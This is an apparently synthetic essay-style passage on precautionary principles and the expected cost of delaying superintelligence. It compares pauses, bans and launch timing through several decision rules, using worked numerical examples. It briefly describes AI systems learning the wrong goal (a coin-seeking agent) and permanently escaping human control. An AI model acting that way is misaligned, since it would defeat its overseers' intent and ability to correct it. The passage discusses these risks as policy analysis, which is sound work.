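# Precaution, Option Value and the Cost of Delaying Transformative Technology

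## Existential risk, irreversible loss and the kinds of delay

In debates about technology, precaution means acting against a serious possible harm before anyone has proved it will happen. The usual precaution against a dangerous new technology is delay. Delay keeps a choice open, which can be valuable in itself, but it also forgoes whatever good the technology would have done in the meantime. This trade-off is hardest to judge when the technology might irreversibly end humanity but might also save a great many lives.

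In the simplest case, a society can build a powerful technology. If it launches now, there is some chance, say one in ten, that everyone dies; otherwise the technology cures most diseases and makes people far richer. The society could instead wait, losing some years of cures and wealth while researchers try to reduce the risk, or it could never launch.

Some writers compare launching superintelligence to Russian roulette. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) prefers to compare it to a heart patient's decision about a risky operation. The operation might kill the patient today, but without it the disease probably will within months, and waiting may or may not bring a more skilful surgeon. Unlike a roulette player, who can put the gun down unharmed, the patient is in danger either way. Which comparison fits better depends on how dangerous it is to wait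 and how much safer launching becomes with time, which neither analogy can establish. Treating the launch as a single event is also a simplification. Bostrom grants that it might come as many small deployments, but expects the problem to have the same structure.

### The basic terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A 1% existential risk this century means a one in a hundred chance of such an outcome by 2100. The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually anyway, if only through the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe is dying out early. Humanity could also lose its potential without going extinct. Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, gave two examples in an interview with Andy Fitch: a ruined world in which people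 remain foragers for ever, and a global totalitarian regime that nobody can ever overthrow. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use a narrower definition, which covers only catastrophes that kill everyone or permanently reduce global welfare to about zero.

A loss is irreversible when it cannot be undone later at any acceptable cost. A rich country can spend $100 million to remove a dam it regrets building, but no amount of money will bring back a fish species that the dam wiped out. Irreversibility also undermines the usual way of learning about danger, which is observing failures. As Ord told Fitch, measuring a 1% risk by experiment might take a thousand trials and ten failures, and there are no past cases of existential catastrophe. Ord also recognized that institutions that take "never fail, not even once" to heart may overprotect, and so diminish humanity's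 potential in a different way.

The expected value of a choice is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added up. A policy with a 90% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 10% chance of losing 5,000 has an expected value of 900 − 500 = 400 lives saved.

A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries die at a rate of roughly 0.07% a year. Someone who kept that rate for life would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, which Bostrom rounds to 1,400.

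Even a low yearly risk accumulates over time. If an event has probability *h* of happening each year, the chance of avoiding it for *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ, and the chance that it happens at least once in that time is 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ.

| Yearly hazard | Over 10 years | Over 50 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |

So a danger that looks negligible in any one year, at one in a thousand, comes to nearly one in ten over a century.

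Discounting means counting a benefit for less the later it arrives. At 3% a year, a year of life enjoyed fifty years from now counts as 0.23 of a year enjoyed today, and at 1.5% it counts as 0.48. Bostrom uses both rates to represent only pure impatience, because his calculation accounts separately for the chance of dying before the benefit arrives. The choice of rate greatly affects how much the distant future counts. At 3%, a benefit 500 years away counts for less than a two-millionth of the same benefit now, so extinction counts as little worse than losing the next few generations.

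### Where the danger lies, and who counts

A state risk builds up for as long as we stay in a given situation. *State vs. step risk*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses asteroids as the example: if nobody deflects them, the chance that one of a given size hits Earth by 2030 is higher than the chance that one does so by 2029. A transition risk, which some authors call a "step risk", comes from making a particular change, however long we wait before making it. The page gives AI as perhaps the clearest case of a transition risk.

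Delay reduces a transition risk only if somebody uses the time to make the transition safer. This qualifies the view, roughly as Fitch put it to Ord, that state risks call for speed and transition risks for care.

Suppose that launching today carries a 10% risk of extinction, and that twenty years of safety research would halve it. If the background state risk is 0.1% a year, and a successful launch would end it, humanity's chance of survival is 90% with an immediate launch and about 93% with the delay. If the state risk is instead 0.5% a year, the chance with the delay is 86%. The case for delay may therefore depend on whether transition risk falls faster than state risk accumulates.

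In his earlier book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom judged the state risks before advanced AI to be low relative to the transition risk of AI itself. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group post on that book, records an objection from Kenzi Amodei. We see no trace of other civilisations among some 10²² detectable stars, so something apparently stops nearly all of them from spreading. A runaway AI that spread through space would be as visible as its makers, so the obstacle is probably something else, and it may strike before AI arrives. The state risk could therefore be much higher than it looks. The argument is ingenious but fragile. Commenters on the post replied that an AI might destroy its makers without ever leaving home, and the obstacle may in any case be the origin of life, which we have already passed.

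The other distinction concerns whose interests count. A person-affecting view counts only people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose, while an impersonal view also counts people whose existence depends on our choice. On a person-affecting view, delay is a serious loss, because about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and a successful launch might have saved many of them. On an impersonal view, a few decades of delay can be a small loss compared with extinction, which would also prevent all later generations from existing.

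Neither view settles the matter alone. *Superintelligence 27* notes that someone who cares only about people now alive should become more cautious once those people have a fair prospect of very long lives by some other route, since they then have more to lose. Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the person-affecting side, but he warned readers of the online version that it leaves out important factors that an all-things-considered answer would need.

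### What "delay" can mean

People who argue about delaying a technology often have different measures in mind. The mildest is a slowdown, which lowers the pace of work without halting it. Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed this kind of "pacing" in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

The effect of a pause, meaning a temporary halt, depends a good deal on when it happens. A pause before development stops work while nobody can yet build the dangerous system, so researchers may have little to study. Amodei thinks the AI pause proposed in 2023 made little sense for this reason, since the models of that time were too weak to show the behaviour that worries people now. In a pause between capability and deployment, the system exists but its makers hold it back. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest during this pause, because researchers can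 study the actual system, and he expects the gains to shrink within a few years. This is a guess about how research will go, and it assumes that a finished system does no harm while it stays in the laboratory and that rivals leave time for the pause.

A conditional moratorium lasts until a stated condition is met, such as a system passing a set of tests, rather than until a fixed date. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026) separates two jobs such a scheme has to do: "red-lighting", which halts progress, and "green-lighting", which approves the next step once it is safe enough. Green-lighting is harder to set up between countries, because an international body that tests and approves systems may need to see algorithms that each country wants to keep secret.

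A ban is a halt with no planned end. The usual example is the call by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, for a global ban on advanced AI, on the computing infrastructure behind it and on research into better algorithms. Even this example does not fully fit the definition, because although their treaty would have unlimited duration, Bostrom reads them as wanting humanity to build superintelligence eventually, after a very long wait. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a halt covering all relevant companies and governments, but the word "premature" in its title also suggests that there could be a right time.

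Carlsmith also distinguishes being able to stop from stopping. "Building the brakes" means creating the laws, monitoring and agreements that would make a halt possible if stronger evidence of danger appeared. Someone can favour building them and still oppose a halt today.

### Why AI is the main case, and why estimates of its risk differ

Most recent writing on harmful delay is about superintelligence. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) quotes a survey that defined it as machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". Such a system might cure diseases and guard against other dangers, so waiting for it does harm. It might also permanently escape human control.

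Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. It is difficult partly because a system can learn the wrong lesson from good training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In a game, researchers can fix the training and try again, but in the report's "loss of control" scenarios, regaining control of an AI system is extremely costly or impossible. This is close to the definition of irreversible given above.

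The psychologist Julian Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed the answers of 1,321 AI researchers to a 2023 survey that asked for the probability of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Anyone who wants an expected value and gives every respondent equal weight has to use the mean, which is about three times the median.

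Prominent individuals disagree even more widely. The news site Axios, in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), lists estimates of 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, 10–25% from Amodei and 10–20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. It reports that Yann LeCun, another pioneer, considers such an outcome much less likely than nuclear holocaust. Hinton calls all such numbers wild guesses.

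Some of this spread reflects differences in the outcomes, periods and conditions being estimated, rather than disagreement about the risk. Mathematician Sergiu Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three recent estimates of extinction risk from researchers who work or have worked at leading AI companies. Evan Hubinger's is above 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving's is about 50%, with no period stated. Marcus Williams's, as reported, is 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, so it already assumes no delay. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on a survey from May and June 2026, used a lower threshold than extinction, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. The median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 2%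 if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

The rest is real disagreement that more polling will not remove. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* traces it to differing views about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also split over whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a large one. Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks many people dismiss the danger because they find a "rogue" AI implausible, and so overlook what humans might do with the power such systems give them. There is no record of past launches to check any of this against.

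### Two questions that need separate answers

Arguments for delay under this much uncertainty often confuse the question of whether precaution can justify a delay that has lower expected value than going ahead with the question of whether waiting has the higher expected value once one counts what people will learn in the meantime.

A delay can make catastrophe less likely and still lower expected value. Suppose a successful launch today is worth 100, a catastrophe −400 and never launching 0, and the chance of catastrophe is 10%. Launching now has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400 = 50. Now suppose a ten-year delay reduces the benefits of success by a fifth, while safety work lowers the risk to 8%. Waiting and then launching has an expected value of 0.92 × 80 − 0.08 × 400 = 41.6, which is 8.4 lower. Anyone who still favors the delay needs a reason other than expected value. A precautionary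 principle, a rule that calls for action against a serious possible harm before there is proof, might supply one.

Suppose instead that safety work achieves nothing in the ten years, but researchers develop a test that shows for certain whether this technology is the dangerous kind, and society scraps it if it is. With everything else unchanged, waiting is now worth 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 0 = 72, which is more than 50. Ordinary expected value is enough to justify this delay, without any special principle. Economists use the term quasi-option value for the extra value of waiting that comes from being able to act on new information.

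The value of −400 for the catastrophe was arbitrary, and the result depends heavily on it. Someone who counts future generations could easily judge the catastrophe ten times worse, at −4,000. If the delay includes no test, launching now is then worth −310, waiting and then launching is worth about −246, and never launching is the best option at 0. Two people can therefore agree on every probability and reject any special rule of precaution, yet still disagree about the delay because they disagree about how bad extinction would be.

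## What precautionary principles say, and whether they also forbid delay

Someone who favours a delay that lowers expected value needs a rule other than maximising expected value to defend it, and there are many precautionary rules to choose from. According to *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, 2023), the first international agreement to mention the precautionary principle explicitly was the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. Much of the principle's appeal comes from past failures. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. By the time scientists had established its link with lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

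Most versions of the precautionary principle share a three-part structure that the philosophers Per Sandin and Neil Manson described. A harm condition sets how bad the threatened outcome must be, a knowledge condition sets how much evidence for it there must be, and a remedy is what to do when both conditions are met. Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, treats all three parts as adjustable. One version bans an activity if it might possibly lead to irreversible harm. A much milder version requires using an alternative, where feasible, if there is some scientific evidence that the activity will lead to such harm. Whether the principle supports delaying AI therefore depends on which harm condition, knowledge condition and remedy it uses.

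### Rio and Wingspread

The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration on environment and development. If serious or irreversible damage threatens, governments may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The best-known strong version comes from a 1998 meeting at Wingspread, attended by about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists. Under the Wingspread statement, when an activity threatens health or the environment, society should take precautions even before science has fully established cause and effect, and whoever proposes the activity bears the burden of proof.

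Neither group was thinking about human extinction, but both rules extend to it easily. Under Rio, the lack of proof that a technology could cause extinction is not a valid argument against delaying it. That matters for AI because there are no past extinctions to supply the proof. But Rio does not require a delay, and an opponent can accept that the danger is serious while arguing that the harms of a pause would outweigh its benefits.

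Wingspread is much more demanding. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that it requires developers to show safety to some agreed standard. Some critics misread it as requiring proof of absolute safety, which would stop almost everything. How much it forbids depends mostly on the standard. Suppose a regulator wants good evidence that the chance of extinction is below one in a thousand. In the earlier example, ten years of safety research lowered the risk from 10% to 8%, so the developer would still fail by a wide margin and the delay would have no foreseeable end. The developer also couldn't meet the standard by experiment, for the reason Ord gave.

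One advantage of putting the burden of proof on developers is that it gives them a reason to study whether their products are harmful. If a company may sell anything not yet proved harmful, it has a reason to avoid looking. The Wingspread statement also calls for examining all the alternatives, including doing nothing, which should bring the costs of delay into view, but it does not explain how to weigh them.

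Most legal texts fall between the two. Under them, the possibility of severe, irreversible damage is a reason for precaution, but other reasons can outweigh it. That is sensible, but it does little to settle the case of AI.

### Gardiner's core principle

In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to identify the cases in which strong precaution is clearly rational. He started from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In his example, option A leads to either winning $100 or being shot, and option B leads to either winning $50 or getting a slap on the wrist. Most people would choose B if they had no idea of the odds, as maximin recommends.

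As a general rule, maximin is far too cautious. If one option pays 7 or 6 and another pays 15 or 5, maximin picks the first, giving up a chance of 15 to avoid getting 5 instead of 6. So Gardiner adapted some restrictions from John Rawls's theory of justice. His core principle permits maximin only when all of these hold:

- nobody can attach reliable probabilities to the outcomes;
- the people deciding care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
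- the rejected options could have unacceptable outcomes;
- the threats are realistic.

Advanced AI comes close to meeting the condition about probabilities, because researchers disagreed widely in the survey that Kauk reanalysed. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein asks whether the chance of AI causing horrific harm within fifty years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has a basis for answering. This is "Knightian uncertainty", named after the economist Frank Knight, in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them.

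Sunstein also thinks that pure cases are rare, because regulators can often give at least a range of probabilities, and sometimes a range is enough. With the earlier values of 100 for success, −400 for catastrophe and 0 for never launching, a launch with a probability *p* of catastrophe has an expected value of 100 − 500*p*, so it beats never launching whenever *p* is below 20%. If everyone agreed that the risk lay between 1% and 5%, nobody would need maximin. The range in that survey, 0% to 70%, is too wide to decide the matter because it includes risks on both sides of 20%. If the catastrophe counts as −4,000, the break-even risk falls to about 2.4%, and even a range of 1% to 5% is too wide.

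The threat also seems realistic enough, given how many researchers take it seriously, although LeCun would disagree. Sunstein notices that dismissing a threat as unrealistic already involves judging its probability, which was supposed to be impossible. Gardiner can reply that people sometimes know that a probability is trivial even when they can't estimate larger ones.

Extinction is plainly an unacceptable outcome, but maximin compares only worst cases. It gives no reason to prefer a pause followed by a launch with an 8% risk to a launch today, because both could end in extinction. A society can rule out that worst case only if it never launches, or launches only once the danger has gone, and if nothing else could wipe it out while it waits. Gardiner's principle therefore supports a ban more readily than a pause.

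However, the condition that the forgone gains matter little is hardest to meet for a ban. Gardiner argued that climate change met it because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilizing emissions. But a safe superintelligence might prevent many deaths, and someone with a fatal disease has good reason to care about gains above the status quo. Sunstein objects that eliminating AI's worst cases would mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. A short pause gives up less, but some people whom the technology might have saved would still die before it ended.

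The economist Jonathan Aldred takes "care little" for gains to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could compensate for them. This reading allows the principle to apply to AI, but it assumes much of what the two sides dispute. People who accept small risks of death every day for modest benefits do not seem to regard their own deaths that way, and a defender of this reading would have to explain why extinction is different in kind.

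Steel finds the principle unhelpful even when all four conditions hold, because many rules that normally conflict with maximin then agree with it. This makes the decision easy but gives no guidance about which rule to follow as the conditions loosen. For AI, at least one condition has loosened a good deal. Another critic argues in *There is no core to precaution* (2009) that Gardiner did not capture our intuitions about precaution at all, and that a handful of different practices used in navigation match them better.

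### Taleb's ruin argument

Nassim Taleb, known for his work on rare and extreme events, wants a rule that applies to fewer cases but has no exceptions. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) would forbid an action that might cause severe global harm unless scientists are nearly certain that it is safe. They reserve this rule for "ruin", or irreversible harm to a whole system, such as human extinction. A nuclear accident is terrible but mostly local, so they would leave small-scale nuclear power to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They apply the rule to genetically modified crops because these can spread uncontrollably.

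Part of their case is that the chance of ruin builds up over independent trials, by the same formula as a yearly hazard builds up over time. Suppose that every new generation of AI carries a 1% chance of ruin and developers launch two generations a year. After ten years the cumulative chance is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, and after fifty years it is 63%. Someone who approves each launch because 1% is a small risk ends up accepting this cumulative risk without ever deciding to.

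This is a good argument against judging launches one at a time. But the chance of ruin approaches certainty only if the risk of each launch does not shrink fast enough. If the risk halves with each launch, from 1% to 0.5% to 0.25% and so on, the total never exceeds 2%, however many launches there are. And if superintelligence arrives in one decisive launch, there are no repeated launches to add to the original risk.

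Taleb and colleagues' other argument would apply even to a single launch. They measure harm by adding up the destruction over all the time it lasts. Ruin lasts for ever, so they count it as infinitely bad, which means any non-zero chance of it outweighs every finite benefit. They also treat scepticism about scientific models as a reason for more caution, because greater uncertainty makes extreme outcomes, both good and bad, more likely, and no gain can undo ruin.

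Infinity is a poor measure of the harm of extinction. Greaves pointed out that if extinction only brings forward an end that was coming anyway, the loss may be enormous without being infinite. Treating the loss as infinite also gives a 10% chance of extinction the same expected value as a one-in-a-million chance, so making AI a hundred thousand times safer would count as no improvement.

The most damaging reply is that the status quo also carries a chance of ruin, which grows the longer we wait. If ruin is infinitely bad, then launching and waiting both have infinitely negative expected value, so comparing their expected values can't tell us which to choose.

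Taleb and colleagues can partly answer the objection that their principle also forbids delay. They treat the ordinary risks of nature as practically zero, because the Earth has come through trillions of natural variations over three billion years. That record doesn't show that the risks from nuclear weapons or engineered viruses are small, since both are recent and man-made. They also reject the argument that genetically modified crops would prevent famine, comparing it to playing Russian roulette to escape poverty. The comparison is somewhat persuasive, because neither poverty nor famine is ruin in their sense, but it is much less so against someone who wants AI in order to prevent extinction from another cause.

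They also warn that new interventions against a threat can create systemic risks of their own, and they prefer removing the dangerous activity to adding an intervention. A pause looks like removal, but a worldwide system to monitor computers and enforce the pause would be a new intervention with few precedents.

### Does a strong principle forbid everything?

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, had already used the dangers of the status quo as a general objection to a strong precautionary principle, one that demands regulation even when nobody can show that significant harm is likely. Every step, including inaction, creates some risk, so he concluded that the principle "leads in no direction at all". In an earlier article for the Cato Institute, he specified that the strong version, unlike the weak one, covers more than serious or irreversible damage.

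Applied to AI, the objection is that a rule triggered by any possible harm would forbid launching, pausing and slowing down. Launching might kill everyone, people might die during a pause whom a new medicine would have saved, and a slowdown might lead to some of both harms. The harms of restraint are also easy to overlook, because people rarely miss a technology they never had. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar mention that banning pesticides in developing countries may help malaria spread.

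Weak principles do rule some things out, although critics often also call them trivial because no reasonable person insists on complete certainty before taking precautions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points to many historical cases in which opponents of regulation did rely on the absence of irrefutable proof. A weak principle also counts against any decision method that needs reliable probabilities before it can recommend anything.

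The charge of paralysis is harder to answer, and Steel shows why some popular replies fail. One reply is to ignore threats that fall below a minimum level of evidence, but the harmful effects of a precaution may also exceed that minimum. Another reply is that the duty to avoid doing harm outweighs the duty to do good. But a government acts when it regulates, so the harm caused by an enforced AI pause or a chemical ban is harm the government does. A company that holds back its own system could more plausibly claim that it is only refraining from action. The legal scholar Noah Sachs replies that the strong principle shifts the burden of proof without demanding zero risk or ignoring trade-offs. That fairly describes the view of many supporters, but it leaves open which trade-offs are acceptable.

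#### Unequal threats

A better reply is that the threats from acting and from delaying are not symmetrical. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Sunstein's objection assumes that any risk at all can trigger the principle and that the risks of acting and not acting are about equal. If only a threat of extinction triggers the principle, launching AI may trigger it but a late medicine does not, however many people die waiting for it, so the principle would weigh only against launching.

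Some historical evidence supports this. Steel's review of past regulation found that ignoring early warnings had often led to serious and lasting harm. Many supposed cases of excessive precaution turned out to involve no regulation, or mild and easily reversed measures such as warning labels on products containing saccharin. This is decent evidence that governments have tended to act too late on environmental and health hazards. It is much weaker evidence about halting a technology worldwide, which would be a far more drastic step than a warning label. The asymmetry also disappears if delay could end in extinction.

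#### Steel's consistency test

Steel bases his own answer on proportionality, the idea that a precaution should match the threat. He defines proportionality by two requirements, consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that a version of the precautionary principle cannot justify a precaution that it also recommends against. Efficiency means choosing the less costly of the precautions that are consistent in this sense.

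One version of the precautionary principle forbids any act that could plausibly lead to human extinction. This rules out launching AI. But if a long pause could also plausibly lead to extinction, for example through an engineered pandemic that a safe AI would have stopped, then the principle rules out the pause too and so cannot justify it.

Steel's remedy is to specify the harm that society wants to avoid, then look for the least demanding knowledge condition that gives a consistent answer. If the estimated risk of extinction is 10% for a launch and 2% for the pause, a threshold just above 2% rules out the launch and allows the pause. Efficiency favours a short pause over a ban if the pause brings the risk of launching below the threshold. The ten years of research, which lowered the risk only to 8%, would not be enough.

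Changing the harm condition can reverse the result. If the rule covers any act that may lead to a million deaths, the pause could also fail, because more than a million people might die waiting for the technology. This test improves on most versions of the precautionary principle because supporters of delay must judge it by the same standard as launching. But they still have to choose the harm and estimate the risks of launching and of delaying, which are the main points of disagreement about AI.

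#### Sunstein on the worst case

Sunstein never rejected all worst-case reasoning. His 2024 article defends maximin against the common objection that only an infinitely risk-averse person would follow it. It would be silly to refuse a 99.9999% chance of great wealth because of a 0.0001% chance of something terrible, but that example includes probabilities, which are unavailable under Knightian uncertainty.

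When the probabilities are unknown, he would ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what society loses by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology might bring either net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million. Maximin favours a ban, but a ban would be foolish because a country can easily bear a loss of $10 million. Maximin becomes far more attractive when the worst case is extinction.

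AI is a hard case because extinction is far worse than any other outcome, but giving up advanced AI might mean giving up a great deal. Sunstein sees serious problems for maximin when eliminating the worst case is very costly, forgoes large benefits or possible "miracles", or creates uncertain risks of its own. A long delay to AI might raise all of these problems. A short pause might avoid most of them, but it would not eliminate the worst case.

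### Putting catastrophe first

Lexical precaution ranks options first by how well they avoid catastrophe, and uses ordinary costs and benefits only to break ties. A dictionary orders words in a similar way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

The philosopher Martin Peterson formulated a crude version of the precautionary principle that rules out every option with a non-zero chance of an outcome below some set level. When every option carries some risk of catastrophe, this rules them all out. Comparing probabilities works better because it can guide a choice even when no option is safe. In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2024), Rush Stewart examines a rule that makes an act unacceptable if it is more likely than the alternative to lead to catastrophe.

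In the earlier example, a twenty-year delay lowers the total risk of extinction from 10% to about 7% if the background risk is 0.1% a year, so lexical precaution requires the delay. If the background risk is 0.5% a year, the delay raises the total to about 14%, and the rule requires an immediate launch. Neither the deaths during those twenty years nor the wealth that society forgoes affects what the rule requires.

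Such a rule can also forbid a permanent ban. A society that never launches faces the background risk indefinitely, and even at 0.1% a year, the chance of extinction over a thousand years is 63%. If a successful launch would end that risk, the strictest concern for survival favours launching at some point. The answer depends on how far ahead one looks, since the ban is the safest option over the first twenty years, with about a 2% chance of extinction.

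*Trade-offs and the precautionary principle* (2023), by Steel and Paul Bartha, extends the lexical approach to dividing resources among several possible catastrophes. Suppose a budget could cut either the risk of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 8% or the independent risk of a catastrophic pandemic from 3% to 2%. The chance of avoiding both is 89.2% if the money is spent on AI risk and 88.2% if it is spent on pandemic risk, so a rule that ranks options by their overall chance of avoiding catastrophe favours reducing AI risk. Facing several possible catastrophes therefore need not cause paralysis if decision-makers can estimate the probabilities.

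The more serious difficulty is that lexical precaution gives avoiding catastrophe absolute priority. If one option carries a 5% risk of catastrophe and another a 4.999% risk, it picks the second even if that means giving up almost everything else people value. Stefánsson's *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* notes that most defenders avoid this absolutism by accepting some trade-offs between catastrophic risk and ordinary goods, but he argues that doing so creates other problems. Lexical precaution also needs a threshold for catastrophe, and two disasters that hardly differ can fall on either side of it, so that one counts as an ordinary loss while the other outweighs all ordinary losses.

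Building on Peterson's work, Stewart proves that some versions of the precautionary principle are inconsistent with modest principles of choice. Suppose two policies are equally likely to cause extinction, but the second is more likely to cure cancer. A precautionary rule that treats equally dangerous acts as equally acceptable must allow either. Yet only the second seems acceptable, since it differs from the first only in making a worse outcome less likely. The proof does not assume that people can compare every probability or every value, so appealing to deep uncertainty does not avoid the result.

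A lexical rule that breaks ties by ordinary benefits escapes this result, and Stewart grants that a defender might drop the clause about equally dangerous acts. His other result, for a version without that clause, assumes roughly that a small enough change in the risk of catastrophe can be offset by better prospects elsewhere. Anyone who believes in lexical precaution will reject that assumption, so this result mainly shows what they have to give up.

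Lexical precaution gives no guidance when nobody can tell which option is more dangerous. Stewart mentions slowing AI research as a case where the consequences are hard to estimate, since it might help prevent extinction or might delay large improvements in millions of lives.

### Which versions accept a costly delay

The ten-year delay in the earlier example is a convenient test because it lowered the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 8% but also lowered expected value from 50 to 41.6.

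Another rule allows this delay without giving catastrophe absolute priority. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, the philosopher Lara Buchak (2019) argues that a rational person may give extra weight to worse outcomes while still counting the better ones. The person starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, multiplied by a function of its probability. A cautious person might square the probability.

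Launching now has a 90% chance of success, worth 100, and a 10% chance of failure, worth −400. Success is 500 better than failure, so the risk-weighted value is −400 + 0.9² × 500 = 5. Waiting raises the chance of success to 92% but lowers its value to 80, which gives −400 + 0.92² × 480 ≈ 6.3. Waiting therefore has a slightly higher risk-weighted value, although its expected value is lower.

Buchak's rule works with known probabilities, unlike Gardiner's. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), she argues that giving more weight to bad scenarios is a better basis for precaution than aversion to unknown odds. For climate policy, she proposes that when we do not know other people's attitudes to risk, we should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. The argument applies less well to AI, because in her climate model future people suffer the disaster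 while present people pay to prevent it, whereas with AI, people alive today could die from either a failed launch or a long delay.

The table applies each rule to the ten-year delay, leaving out background risk.

| Rule | Does it accept the delay? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | No | 41.6 is less than 50 |
| Rio | Not by itself | It rules out lack of proof as an excuse, but supports only cost-effective measures |
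| Wingspread | Yes, and probably a longer one | A risk of 8% would fail any demanding standard of safety |
| Gardiner's core principle | No | The probabilities are known, and both options have the same worst case |
| Ruin argument | Yes, and a longer one | No benefit can outweigh a real chance of ruin |
| Lexical precaution | Yes | 8% is less than 10%, though never launching is better still |
| Steel's consistency and efficiency | It depends | The result varies with the harm and evidence chosen, and with whether a cheaper precaution would do |
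| Risk-weighted value, using the square | Yes, narrowly | 6.3 is more than 5 |

The ruin argument and lexical precaution would justify the delay even if it destroyed 99% of the benefits of success, because the size of that loss is irrelevant under both. Buchak's rule sets a limit. If probabilities are weighted by squaring them, a delay that lowers the risk from 10% to 8% justifies losing at most about 21% of those benefits, compared with about 11% under plain expected value. Someone who follows Buchak's rule can therefore defend a delay whose expected losses exceed its expected benefits without having to accept unlimited losses.

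## How high a price precaution may demand

Buchak's rule limits what a society should give up for a delay when everyone knows what the delay will achieve. But regulators usually have to decide how long to keep studying a danger without knowing what they will find. In *The Black Hole Challenge*, the philosopher Christian Munthe (2019) asks what could ever justify ending such study.

The price of precaution is Munthe's term for everything a precaution costs. Direct costs are the money and labour spent on investigation. Indirect costs are the new risks that investigation creates, and opportunity costs are the benefits that are delayed or lost. Suppose a new crop would let farmers use less pesticide but might damage ecosystems in the long run. The price of precaution would then include the extra pesticide that farmers spray while ecologists study the crop.

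The earlier figures for a ten-year delay to AI counted only the loss from its benefits arriving late, which is 18.4. Suppose the research also costs 3 on the same scale, and there is a 0.5% chance that the researchers themselves cause the catastrophe, perhaps by building a dangerous system in order to study it. That extra risk adds a loss of 2.4, which brings the total to 23.8, while cutting the launch risk from 10% to 8% is worth only 10.

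Under Steel's efficiency requirement, a society should achieve a given level of precaution with as little sacrifice as possible, but the requirement doesn't set that level. Munthe thinks institutions can set it by convention for ordinary hazards. A drug regulator, for example, asks for a set kind of evidence and then decides. Nobody has to prove that this was exactly the right point to stop, because at some stage reaching a decision matters more than being a little surer.

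### The black hole challenge

Munthe doubts that convention is enough when the possible harm is "ultimate", meaning that it would destroy everything of value, or nearly everything. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Every real decision leaves some relevant facts unknown, and further inquiry might uncover more of them.
2. A possible harm gives us a moral reason to inquire further before acting, and the worse the harm, the stronger the reason.
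3. An ultimate harm is so bad that this reason outweighs anything else we could do with the time and money, even if the harm is very unlikely.
4. So it is never right to stop inquiring and decide.

Each existential risk then uses up the resources for all other projects. An asteroid requires endless spending, and a new technology requires endless delay as well. Economising does not help, because whatever society saves on one line of inquiry goes into the next.

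The weakest premise is that an ultimate harm outweighs everything else. If the harm is finite and research has diminishing returns, an expected-value calculation gives a stopping point. Suppose a launch today carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. Success today is worth 100, and each year of delay reduces that value by 2. Leaving out background risk, the best time to launch is after 9 years if catastrophe counts as −400 and after 29 years if it counts as −4,000, while at −40,000 it is best never to launch.

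So the challenge remains even when the stakes are finite, because a large enough harm still justifies waiting forever. Munthe thinks such calculations can show that some gaps in knowledge don't matter, because closing them would not change the decision, but that they leave most gaps unresolved. The example also needed a figure for how fast research lowers the risk, which nobody knows for AI.

### Pascal's wager

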